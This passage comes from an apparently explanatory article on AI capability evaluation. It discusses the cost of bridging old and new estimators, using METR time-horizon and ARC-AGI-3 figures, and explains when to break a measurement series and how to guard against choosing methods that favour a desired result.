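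A single anchor at 1 billion parameters would have made X and Y look alike, with differences of 21 and 17. Averaging over all five anchors would also have hidden the problem.

### What bridging costs, and when to break a series

Bridging can take a lot of time and money. METR runs each model about 1,000 times and says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. At that rate, testing five anchors under two versions would take about 10,000 runs. The eight ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table above cost about $226,000 for one model. LLC estimation is less demanding, but three repeats with each of two estimators on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would still use about 21 GPU-hours.

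Teams can save money by reusing old readings instead of rerunning the old estimator, but something else may have changed since those readings were taken, such as a model served online or a library the estimator depends on. Teams can check this cheaply by rerunning the old estimator on one or two anchors. If the new readings don't match the old ones, the series had already drifted before the planned change.

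Because bridging takes effort, teams also have a reason to keep a bad estimator, which can be worse than breaking the series. METR's old task set had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the upper limit of its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks in the new set, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate. METR decided this improvement was worth slightly changing what the horizon measures.

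The improvement was partial because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the times for the rest. It also didn't last long. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Keeping the old tasks for consistency would have produced an unbroken series that couldn't distinguish the strongest models.

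Frequent changes give people more chances to choose the method that produces the result they want. A company could adopt a new harness when it raises the company's own scores, or a new fitting method when it makes a worrying trend look flatter. Each change might be defensible on its own even if together they favour one result. This is a good reason to set the tolerance before the bridging runs and to have someone without a stake in the result approve the switch.

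When an estimator is known to be wrong, the team should replace it even if no correction can make the old and new results comparable. If the new version is only faster or more convenient, the team can wait and combine several changes into one release, so that it only has to do the bridging once. The team still needs to test each change separately on a few anchors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel on today's models but not on larger ones.
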